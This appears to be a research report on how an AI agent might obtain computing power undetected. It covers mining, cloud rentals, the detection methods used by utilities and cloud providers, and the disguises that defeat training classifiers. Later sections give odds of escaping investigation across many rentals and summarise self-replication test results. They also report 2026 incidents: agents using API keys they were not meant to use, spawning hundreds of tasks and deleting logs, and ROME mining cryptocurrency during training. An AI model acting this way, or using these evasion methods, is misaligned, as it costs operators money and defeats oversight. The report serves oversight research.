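An AI agent could mine cryptocurrency to earn money, and one began mining during its training. Mining on rented machines would probably lose money, as Charles Parks's mining would have if he had paid his cloud bills.

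### Which mining hardware can run AI

Bitcoin miners use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips that can only compute one hash function. These chips cannot run an AI model, so Bitcoin's hash rate cannot be converted into FLOP or H100-equivalents.

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a different hash function that constantly read from a large file in memory. This suited GPUs, so gaming cards became the usual mining hardware. Just before mining ended, Ethereum's hash rate was about 900 trillion guesses a second. A typical card made 30 to 60 million guesses a second, so the network had the equivalent of roughly 15 to 30 million cards, although some of the machines were ASICs.

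In September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, in which participants put up coins as collateral instead of doing computation. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) cites a Cambridge estimate that Ethereum now needs 0.005% as much power as Bitcoin.

Nobody has a full account of what happened to the GPUs. Some miners moved to smaller currencies, such as Ethereum Classic, but these paid far too little in total to support all of Ethereum's former miners. Many sold their cards second-hand, often to gamers. Others rented them out for graphics and AI work, including on GPU marketplaces. CoreWeave, which started as an Ethereum mining company, became one of the largest neoclouds, though mainly by buying new data-centre chips.

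The old cards are of limited use for large models. Many have about 8 GB of memory, so holding Kimi K3's download would take 195 of them. Mining rigs also usually connect their cards through slow links, because mining needs little communication between cards. The cards are better suited to running many copies of a small model.

For AI companies, the most valuable part of a mine is often its electricity supply. A mine converted to an AI data centre can keep its power lines, although its ASICs must be removed. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), CleanSpark, MARA and other American miners are turning the power supply they secured for mining over to AI data centres worth billions of dollars.

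### Renting hash rate to attack Ethereum Classic

Miners can also rent out their hash rate. The buyer chooses where the guesses go and collects any reward, but the owners keep control of the machines. Forkast describes an online platform that matches buyers with sellers. In August 2020, somebody apparently used such a market to take over Ethereum Classic, a small currency that had split from Ethereum in 2016.

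Computers on a proof-of-work network normally accept whichever version of the blockchain contains the most work. Someone with more than half of the hash rate can therefore carry out a 51% attack, building another version in private and publishing it later. This cancels payments that everyone thought were final, so the attacker can spend the same coins again.

The first attack began on 31 July. According to Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic 51% Chain Attack July 31, 2020*, one miner secretly produced more than 3,500 blocks and replaced 12 hours of the currency's history. The blockchain analysis company's follow-up, *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*, found that the attacker had double-spent 807,260 coins, worth $5.6 million.

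The evidence that the attacker rented the hash rate is circumstantial. The price on one rental market rose to a record when the attack began and fell when it ended. Bitquery conceded that this could be chance but thought the timing pointed to the attack. It estimated the cost by assuming that the attacker had bought all 7 trillion guesses a second on offer, at 5 bitcoins per trillion per day, for half a day:

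$$5 \times 7 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 17.5 \text{ bitcoins}$$

Published conversions of that sum range from $170,000 to $204,000. A gaming GPU of the time made perhaps 35 million guesses a second, so the attacker may have rented the equivalent of 200,000 GPUs for about 8 cents per GPU-hour.

People learned what had happened in stages:

- 31 July: the rental price jumped, but the new blocks were still secret and other miners carried on as normal.
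- 1 August: the attacker published the blocks shortly before 05:00 UTC, so everyone could see that the history had changed. CoinDesk (2020) reports that people originally blamed software complications.
- 5 August: Bitquery reported the double-spending. As CoinDesk notes, Ethereum Classic's developers had initially said there was no attack.

A second attack started the same day. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* attributes it to the same miner, who double-spent about 238,000 coins worth $1.68 million, probably using hash rate from the same market. Ethereum Classic Labs, the main development organisation, then hired a law firm to investigate and pursue criminal charges. A third attack on 29 August replaced over 7,000 blocks, about two days of mining, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020).

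If Bitquery is right, somebody rented a vast amount of computing power on an open market, and nobody recognised the purpose in time. The purchase visibly moved the price. But the attacker received only guesses, so an AI agent could not have run a model with the same purchase. The rental also lasted only half a day. Anyone could see the result once the attacker published the blocks, although it took days for the theft to be discovered.

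### Mining in China after the ban

China had about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2019, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners pivot to South-East Asia after China crackdown* (2024). The government banned mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recorded almost no mining in China that July and August. It estimated each country's share from the locations of miners connecting to several large pools.

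In September the reported share jumped to 22.29%, and in January 2022 it was still 21.11%. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in one month. They thought it more likely that many had kept mining throughout while disguising their location, and had grown more confident over time. They had seen misleading locations before. Their data placed 3.06% of the network in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although they knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

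Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power* reports the latest estimate, in which the mining company Luxor put China at 14.05% of the network, or about 145 exahashes a second, in the fourth quarter of 2025. Luxor combines pool data with information about sales of mining machines and the software they run. The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated 15% to 20%, according to Particle.news' *China Quietly Reclaims No. 3 Spot in Bitcoin Mining*.

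Luxor's estimate of China's share is lower than Cambridge's for January 2022, but the whole network had grown so much that the hash rate in China had more than tripled. If the machines used 20 joules per trillion guesses, which is reasonable for fairly recent models, they drew about 2.9 gigawatts. That would power well over a hundred clusters of 10,000 AI GPUs.

Even the distribution of mining among countries is uncertain. Luxor ranked China third, behind the United States and Russia, so at least 28% of mining took place outside the United States. But Weeks, Chan and Ismail write in *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid* that a newer Cambridge report put more than 75% of it inside the United States. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, but they are still hard to reconcile.

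Chinese officials may still have known about the mines. Somebody had to supply the electricity, and local authorities may have tolerated mines that used surplus power. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* says both individuals and companies were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a boom in data-centre building. Outsiders knew that a large industry had survived the ban, but they knew much less about where individual mines were.

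### An attempt to count American mines

Mining is legal in the United States, and several large miners are publicly traded. Even so, the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, could estimate only that mining probably used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity in 2023.

The EIA derived this range from a Cambridge estimate that Bitcoin mining used 67 to 240 terawatt-hours worldwide. The estimate was wide because Cambridge had to infer which machines miners used from which ones would be profitable. The EIA then assumed that 38% of mining took place in the United States, the share from January 2022, which gave 25 to 91 terawatt-hours.

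As a check, the agency compiled a list of mines from company reports, trade publications, news articles and letters to Congress. It found 137 mines but could establish the maximum power for only 101, which together could draw 10,275 megawatts. At 80% of capacity, those 101 would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year, towards the upper end of the range.

To get better figures, the EIA obtained emergency approval in January 2024 for a compulsory monthly survey. The miner Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* stopped the agency from enforcing the survey, and on 1 March the government agreed to withdraw it, as Fortune (2024) reported. It also agreed to destroy the answers it had already received, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), and to seek public comment before collecting such data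 again.

A government can fail to count a large computing industry simply because nobody has to report the figures. Secrecy had little to do with the EIA's difficulty. Some of these mines were very large, including two in Rockdale, Texas, that could each need up to 500 megawatts, and their electricity suppliers and neighbours knew about them. But the suppliers didn't report mining as a separate category, and the EIA had to drop the survey that would have required miners to report it themselves.

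### How Malaysia finds illegal mines

Malaysia has gone further than most countries to find cryptocurrency mines, because many of the country's mines run on stolen electricity. Mining is legal there if operators pay their electricity bills and taxes. Tenaga Nasional, the national electricity company, caught 13,827 premises stealing power for mining between 2020 and November 2025, according to Yunus and Yusof's *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms*. The losses came to RM4.57 billion, or about $1.1 billion. In May 2026 a deputy minister said the theft was still costing RM700 million a year, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026).

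Tenaga Nasional is testing meters on the transformers that supply groups of buildings. If more electricity passes through a transformer than its customers' meters record, someone may be stealing it. The company is also installing smart meters that reveal tampering, and it keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspicious premises. Weeks and colleagues add that the authorities fly drones to look for unexpected heat and police carry handheld sensors to detect irregular power use. Residents sometimes report strange noises.

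Most of the mines are small. Between 2022 and May 2026, Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids, an average of 25 per raid. At 2 kilowatts each, 25 machines draw about 50 kilowatts. In July 2026 police in the state of Johor arrested three men and seized 71 machines from four premises after about a month of mining, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026).

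Many other mines probably lasted longer. Reported losses average about $80,000 per site. At roughly 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 50-kilowatt mine would take more than a year and a half to use that much electricity. This estimate is rough because a few very large mines could raise the average, and no one knows how many sites the authorities have missed.

The transformer meters detect unpaid electricity rather than computing, so they would not flag a miner, or somebody running AI models, who paid for all their electricity. A paying customer may still attract attention in other ways, but not always from officials. Weeks and colleagues describe a mine that moved into a nearly empty shopping mall in early 2022. It was gone by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of it had spread widely.

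### The mine beside a missile base

In June 2022 the company MineOne bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within a mile of an air force base that controls nuclear missiles. It then equipped the site for cryptocurrency mining. MineOne's parent company was registered in the British Virgin Islands and majority-owned by Chinese nationals, according to the presidential order *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (Federal Register, 2024).

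The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review foreign purchases near sensitive military sites. MineOne notified the committee of its purchase only after a tip from the public had led investigators to look into it, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne Cloud Computing* (2024).

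The New York Times reported that the tip came from Microsoft. Microsoft ran a data centre next door that supported the Pentagon, and its national security team wrote to the committee in August 2022, according to Crypto Craft's *Across U.S., Chinese Bitcoin Mines Draw National Security Scrutiny*. In May 2024, 21 months later, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land and remove its equipment.

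The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Acquires 75MW Cheyenne Bitcoin Mining Sites* (2024) puts the installation's two sites at 75 megawatts, enough to power at least 30,000 AI GPUs. The electricity supplier must have known about such a large customer, but the investigation started with information from a neighbour that had its own security staff. The government objected to the foreign owners, the location and equipment that might help with spying. The committee might never have taken an interest in the same building if its owner had been American or its location less sensitive.

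### Would AI GPUs stand out?

An eight-GPU server draws about 10 kilowatts with H100s and 15 kilowatts with B300s. Cooling and other equipment might add 30%. The table compares the totals with the average American home, which uses 10,791 kilowatt-hours a year according to the EIA, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts.

| GPUs | Power, including cooling | Equivalent number of homes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13–20 kW | 11–16 |
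| 800 | 1.3–2 MW | 1,100–1,600 |
| 10,000 | 16–24 MW | 13,000–20,000 |

Eight GPUs would stand out on a household's electricity bill but not on a restaurant's or a small factory's. They draw less than half as much power as the average mine raided in Malaysia, and a utility would have little reason to ask a paying business what they were for.

Eight hundred GPUs would need the electricity supply of a sizeable factory. An ordinary shop or office couldn't provide it, so somebody would usually have to arrange a larger connection with the utility. The utility would then know about a big customer and would probably ask what equipment it planned to install. A building that already had an industrial supply could attract less notice.

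A utility would certainly notice a new site for 10,000 GPUs, which would typically need its own substation or a major connection to an existing one, and months or years of planning. But the government wouldn't necessarily investigate. The Star describes a 20-megawatt mine in China with 10,000 machines, and the EIA says American mines commonly have 10,000 to 20,000. In Texas, a 2025 law on large electricity users applies only to those using at least 75 megawatts, three times the highest figure in the table.

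These signals come from building a new site. An agent that rented GPUs in an existing data centre would use a grid connection the utility had approved long before. The utility bills the operator or a large tenant, not the people who rent machines over the internet, and it expects the building to use a lot of power day and night. One eight-GPU server accounts for about 0.02% of the load in a 100-megawatt data centre.

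Even a workload using 10,000 GPUs might barely change a building's electricity demand if another customer had been using the same GPUs heavily the week before. That many GPUs could fit into roughly the 18 megawatts that DayOne was renting to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit.

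## What a provider can tell about a customer's workload

A company that rents out GPUs can measure individual machines, whereas a utility can measure only a whole building's load. Without reading any of a customer's data, the provider knows how many chips the customer is renting and for how long. It can often also tell how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. The provider can use these measurements to detect a large training run, but they are little help in identifying who or what is running a small inference job.

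### The records a provider already has

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that regulators use these records to oversee AI development. Cloud providers would act as intermediaries, much as banks do in the effort against money laundering. Drawing on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers, they sorted the available information into five kinds:

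| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | How reliable is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, internet address | Yes | Customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Very hard to falsify |
| Cluster measurements | Power, network traffic between machines | Yes | A customer could alter them only by changing the job, probably making it slower |
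| Machine measurements | How busy each GPU's processors and memory are | Some do | The same |
| Contents | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the most reliable source because the provider allocates the machines itself. They also let the provider roughly estimate how much computing a customer could have done, which Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting". The provider reverses the earlier GPU-hours calculation, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s would do about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 12,000 times as much computing.

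A provider can improve the estimate by replacing the assumed utilisation with measurements from the chips, their memory or their power supply. Power is the least exact of these because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Even an accurate total is only an upper limit on the computing used for any one job, since the customer may have run several. Heim and colleagues also recommend tracking the rate of computing, because a customer might do only part of a training run with one provider.

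### Telling training from inference

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs stay almost constantly busy and exchange results in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet. Inference rises and falls with users' requests, and the answers have to go somewhere outside the cluster. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could use such differences as follows:

1. List the hardware configurations that could efficiently train a leading model, and ignore customers who have anything smaller.
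2. Collect measurements from known jobs on those configurations.
3. Use the measurements to set thresholds, or to train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into categories.
4. Verify the identity of each customer who wants such a configuration, and ask what it is for.
5. Compare the customer's answer with the classifier's result, and investigate if they disagree or the result is uncertain.

The first step makes the scheme practical, because it excludes the vast majority of jobs. It also excludes an agent renting a single server.

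The evidence in 2024 was promising but limited. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on data from more than 3,000 jobs at a research computing centre. However, those classifiers distinguished between ten types of AI model, not between training and inference. Researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the data were tidier than a commercial provider's would be.

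### Newer experiments

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether GPU readings can distinguish training from other work. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and processor activity, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs covered training, inference and other work, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier could tell whether a 30-second stretch was training with 98.2% accuracy. For undisguised jobs, accuracy was over 99% even on a GPU model absent from the classifier's training data.

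Training is distinctive partly because it takes more energy. A model learning from a token first processes it much as it would during inference. It then calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step. Training therefore needs roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training as other work and then improved the classifier to catch it. The final version caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It did worst, at 43% to 87%, against disguises whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

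The results assume that nobody can falsify the readings. That assumption is safer for a cloud provider, which normally controls the host machine, than for a government monitoring a company's own data centre. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore measured power from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU and made five-second recordings at ten million measurements a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

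The detector was also tested against four disguises, each of which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule that looks for a brief dip in power when the model updates its parameters raised that figure to at least 98%. All the recordings came from a single GPU, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on others.

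A third approach measures a whole data centre's power use with a single meter. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found this rhythm in at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise tested hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, disguised runs also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

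In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, one large job accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. The method would not help find a tenant with eight GPUs in a shared 100-megawatt building. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also trigger it, because it detects the rhythm rather than the job.

False alarms would be a serious problem for any provider using these classifiers, because most customers aren't hiding anything. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training but wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose a provider had 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were undeclared training runs. It would correctly flag 99 jobs and wrongly flag 303, so about three-quarters of the flagged jobs would be false alarms. Combining many readings from the same job should reduce false alarms. The provider could also require stronger evidence before flagging a job, but it would then miss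 more undeclared training.

The classifiers will need regular updating as hardware and training methods change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that training and inference will become more alike, which would make them harder to tell apart.

### Why a small inference job looks ordinary

An agent that rents a server to run itself is doing inference, and so is a start-up running a customer-service chatbot, so even a perfect classifier would put them in the same category. Both customers might install the same open-weight model on eight B300s, and both would produce bursts of activity as requests arrived. Frequent connections to other websites wouldn't distinguish them either, since start-ups run agents too.

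*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses looking for unusual amounts of inference, for example by somebody searching software for security flaws, but concludes that such use may not be exceptional enough for a cloud provider to notice. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list as unsolved whether providers could use the data they already collect to recognise inference for a cyberattack. Recognising that nobody is directing an agent would be harder still, because its work might be entirely ordinary.

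*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. That finding assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has no more than moderate technical ability. Ansari also points out that identity checks are easier to apply to a few large customers with long training jobs than to a stream of small, automated requests.

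The provider could learn more by reading what is on the machine, but providers generally promise, as AWS does, to do so only in limited circumstances. Some newer processors, including the H100, support "confidential computing", which protects a customer's code and data from the provider. When a customer uses it, the provider can still record hours of use, power consumption and traffic volume, but it can't read the model or its instructions.

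Confidential computing could also let a customer prove a particular fact, such as which model ran, without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought this promising but noted that nobody had fully validated it in commercial use. Even if it works, proving which model ran wouldn't show whether a person controlled it.

An agent that pays by the token is much easier to notice, because the seller could examine the text as well as the amount of use.

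### Purchases from different sellers

A provider can fairly easily add up one customer's use across its own data centres, but its records cover only its own sales, and no one adds up a customer's purchases from different providers. In banking, splitting a large transaction to stay below a reporting limit is called structuring, and researchers use the same term for splitting up computing purchases.

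*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that authorities could detect a large training run split between providers. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model, and that these providers identify their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. It describes the reporting as "only partially implemented". *Distributed and Decentralised Training* also says that detection will be difficult without such reporting. In June 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS wrote that American cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share the results with the government (CNAS, 2026).

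Large training runs are hard to split among providers because few have enough capacity for even a tenth of one. Servers for inference are much easier to find. The October price survey cited earlier covered 34 providers offering H100s. A reporting system for large training jobs would also miss small inference rentals, even if every provider took part.

### The theft at METR

An account holder who checks the bill is better placed than the provider to notice unusual use, because the account holder knows what it meant to buy. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available AI models. METR (2026) reports that they used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, enough to rent about fourteen B300 servers for the same period. Although this was theft rather than a legitimate purchase, it shows how long abnormal use can last when nobody is watching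 the bill.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its staff run large evaluations, so they were used to heavy use and to frequent error messages, many of them spurious.
- Its internal dashboard didn't show every user when requests were exceeding the account's rate limit.
- The model developer had provided the credits for free, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and METR had no way to set one for that key.

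The requests all went through the model developer's systems, but METR recognised the problem and alerted the developer. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and begun monitoring its keys for unusual use.

The warning was much clearer for a small company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI models. In February 2026, somebody used a compromised key to run up a bill of about $82,000 in roughly two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). That is more than 450 times the usual monthly cost. An agent that misused its operator's account would likewise be easier to miss at an organisation that already used AI heavily.

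### Does growth lead to detection?

If one small rental looks ordinary, an agent might try to acquire more computing power by adding similar rentals. AI safety researchers disagree about how much it could acquire this way.

Some think a capable AI would be very hard to remove entirely once it was running outside anyone's control. Sellers in many countries rent out GPUs, often after only light checks. If copies of the AI worked in separate groups, the authorities might find some groups without finding the rest. People who hold this view don't necessarily expect such an AI to get as much hardware as a leading AI company has.

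Others reply that every added machine, payment and task is another chance for the AI to be noticed. Running more copies gets more work done, but it also brings them into contact with more people. On this view, governments could fairly easily cut off the AI's access to paid computing, even if they struggled to stop it from making money. With much less hardware than the leading companies, the AI would also struggle to keep up with them.

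A simple calculation helps to test both positions. Suppose an agent has *n* rentals and each has a probability *p* of coming under investigation in a given month. If the rentals are independent, the chance that none comes under investigation is

$$P(\text{no investigation}) = (1-p)^n$$

| Rentals | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
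| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

These values of *p* are only examples, since nobody has measured the real value for customers who pay their bills. The risk also builds up over time. At 1% a month, the chance that none of ten rentals is investigated is 90% over one month but 30% over a year.

As an agent adds rentals, it therefore becomes likely that at least one will be investigated. But at 1% a month, an average of 99 out of 100 rentals would escape investigation in any given month. Both sides could therefore be right, because most of the agent's copies could keep running after one was noticed. That would depend largely on whether investigators who found one rental could trace the others.

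Training a large model would be riskier than running copies of an existing one, because it needs many machines for a long time. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a developer trying to train a model similar to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on sites with at most 16 H100-equivalents each. Training the original took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that would occupy about 190 such sites for a year. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being investigated each month, the chance that none would be investigated during the year would be about 10%.

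#### What the independence assumption leaves out

An agent's rentals would probably have something in common, such as a source of money, software or connections between the machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI development, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that inspecting one site could expose a whole network through its links to the other sites. One investigation could then end a hundred rentals, though Charles Parks's string of accounts suggests that it wouldn't always do so.

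Before the first discovery, shared links can make an investigation less likely than the formula implies. If a hundred rentals belong to one customer with a good payment record, the provider may make a single decision about that customer. The chance of a month without an investigation could then be closer to 99% than to 37%.

The value of *p* would also change over time. A provider might look more closely at its customers after finding one unsupervised agent, or less closely at a customer who had paid on time for a year.

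An investigation might also fail to identify the agent. If *q* is the chance that an investigator recognises an unsupervised agent, the chance that nobody does so in a month becomes $(1-pq)^n$. With *p* at 1% and *q* at 10%, an agent with 100 rentals would have a 90% chance of going unrecognised for the month. A low *q* is plausible when the bills are up to date and the machines appear to be running ordinary inference.

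The formula also assumes a fixed number of rentals, but an agent could replace the ones it lost. At 1% a month, an agent with 100 rentals would need only about one replacement a month if each investigation ended just one rental. Paying for the rentals would probably be a bigger obstacle. A hundred B300 servers would cost about $6.3 million a month, as much as the fees from 10,000 average freelance projects. Investigators could start from any of those projects' clients, who would far outnumber the rentals.

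## What AI agents have done in tests and real incidents

AI agents have already obtained computing power that nobody asked them to get. In most of the known cases from 2026, they ran up bills on their operators' accounts, and in a few they took machines or money without permission. Testers have also measured whether agents can complete the earlier steps, such as passing an identity check and renting a server.

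### Test results

AISI tests the skills that a model would need to copy itself onto new machines, including buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Models' success rate across eleven of the twenty tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. These eleven tests cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, installing the model on it and keeping access to the machine.

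AISI compared the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 and found that they were better at obtaining money and compute than at installing themselves on a machine or staying there. This suggests that buying compute was not the main obstacle, at least in these tests.

An agent that wanted to replicate would have to get through the whole sequence. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of finishing would be

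$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13$$

In the test, the agent could retry the stages it failed, but on a real service every failed attempt gives somebody another chance to notice. AISI judged in late 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months at the time, so today's open-weight models would probably beat those scores.

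The tests are simplified, and some use simulated services. A simulated provider can check whether an agent fills in a form correctly, but it has no fraud team that changes its methods after losses, no bank behind the payment card, and no salesperson who wants to talk to the buyer. Most importantly for the question of being noticed, a test usually ends when the agent has the machine, so it doesn't measure whether the provider would become suspicious over the following months.

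Tests can also make buying computing power look harder than it is. An agent in a test may have to start with nothing, while many real agents work for someone who already has a cloud account, a payment card and a good billing history. The tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) are newer than AISI's, but they concern agents that break into machines, so they are evidence about theft, not purchases.

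People are also giving agents more ways to handle money. AISI looked at more than 1,000 published tools that connect agents to financial services and sorted them by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents make transfers or trades, not just read data. The study covered only public listings, so it doesn't show how many people used the tools or for what.

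As of late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. The incidents of 2026 don't clearly show this either, but they show agents acquiring resources on their own initiative.

### Servers for a network scan

The agent that ran up the $6,531.30 AWS bill in May 2026 had openly identified itself as an AI. On 9 May it asked to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the techniques used to connect the internet's networks, by posting a request on the site where members register. Lan Tian (2026) reports in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that it introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user, JertLinc, had asked it to index the network. It also said that the AWS key it had been using would expire the following week.

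Members discussed the request in a chat channel the same day. Some worried that an index would involve scanning everyone's machines. One thought the message didn't sound much like an agent and suspected a scam, so even an open announcement left some doubt about who was behind it.

On AWS, the agent planned a scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. Its five servers had 48 virtual processors each and no GPUs, so they would have been poorly suited to running a large model. The agent also rented other services and repeatedly reapplied its setup instructions, which created duplicates. The bill would have paid for a $5-a-month server for 109 years, and members estimated that one such server could have done the job.

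DN42's members had known about the agent for some time before the card charge alerted the operator, but they could not see its AWS account. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, according to InfoQ. The operator concluded that "a better agent" was needed next time. DN42's members banned the original agent and decided that only real people could take part.

### Bills for model use

Three other agents spent their operators' money on AI models or other online services but didn't rent any servers. The best-documented of these cases also cost the least. In July 2026 a developer divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and told each to keep working until it had finished. The sessions ran on a flat-rate subscription. When one of them reached the subscription's usage limit, it wrote programs that called OpenAI's pay-per-token service instead,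 using a key stored in the folder where it was working.

According to *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), these programs made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, at a cost of about $453. They also used a Google key from the same folder. The developer can't tell how much of the Google bill came from the agent, because the company's own product used that key too.

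The developer found the charges on OpenAI's billing dashboard. Codex's own request log showed nothing unusual, because the calls came from separate programs that Codex had written and started. Automatic top-ups charged the developer's card three times, and July's bill came to $812.47, although the developer had entered a spending limit of $600.

This agent switched to another source of computing power when the first ran out, which is roughly what a self-funding agent would have to do. To finish its assigned batch, it used a key that the operator had left accessible but had not meant it to use. The developer had forbidden it to use ChatGPT's website but hadn't thought to mention the paid service. In the developer's experience, another coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, had always asked before spending money.

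#### The 826 Codex tasks

A much larger Codex bill is harder to verify. Cross (2026) writes in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that on 10 July 2026 a user asked the agent to check the user interface of part of a product. The agent started 826 further tasks, which extended to login systems, security, audits and release preparation. They used an estimated $78,000 of tokens, or about $94 per task. The user had no spending limit or bank alert.

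The user had selected GPT-5.5 at a medium setting, but the tasks ran on the more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol in its "Ultra" mode. Vaughan (2026), in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, found that an agent in Ultra mode could not choose a cheaper model for work it delegated, so every helper ran at the most expensive setting. This limitation may explain why the cost multiplied once the agent was in Ultra mode, but not how it switched to that mode from GPT-5.5.

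The $78,000 is an uncertain estimate rather than a billed amount. Cross reports that one group of 104 tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. Even if the other 722 tasks had cost nothing, the rate would be about 53 cents per million tokens, roughly a quarter of what Moonshot charges for input to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The counters may have included the same stored text each time the agent reread it, and sellers usually bill such rereading at a discount. The agent had deleted most of its logs, so the user recovered only summary information about some 2,550 sessions and could not work out why the agent had started so many tasks.

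If the estimate is right, the money would have paid for about 37 days' rental of the eight-GPU B300 server that can hold Kimi K3. The agent did, in a sense, get many more copies of an AI model working for it, but they ran on OpenAI's servers under the user's account, and OpenAI could have stopped them at any time.

#### An accounting agent in a loop

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's security company Mandiant, describes a case in which an agent spent money far faster. A global financial-services company was using the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then repeatedly tried to fix the problem.

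*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a summary from a company that runs its own agents, reports that an AI agent made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in less than an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. That is more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. The agent also disrupted live transactions because it had write access to the affected company's billing databases. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the same figure in its headline.

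The calls cost an average of $3.30 each, enough to buy more than 1.6 million tokens of input from Moonshot, so the agent was either sending very long requests or using an expensive service. It had no apparent use for the results beyond fixing one record. The same $50,000 would have rented the B300 server for 24 days.

### Mining and taking cryptocurrency

Alibaba's ROME agent diverted computing power that its developers were already using to train it. Alibaba researchers described the incident in a technical report at the end of 2025. ROME was practising tasks with tools as part of its reinforcement learning, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

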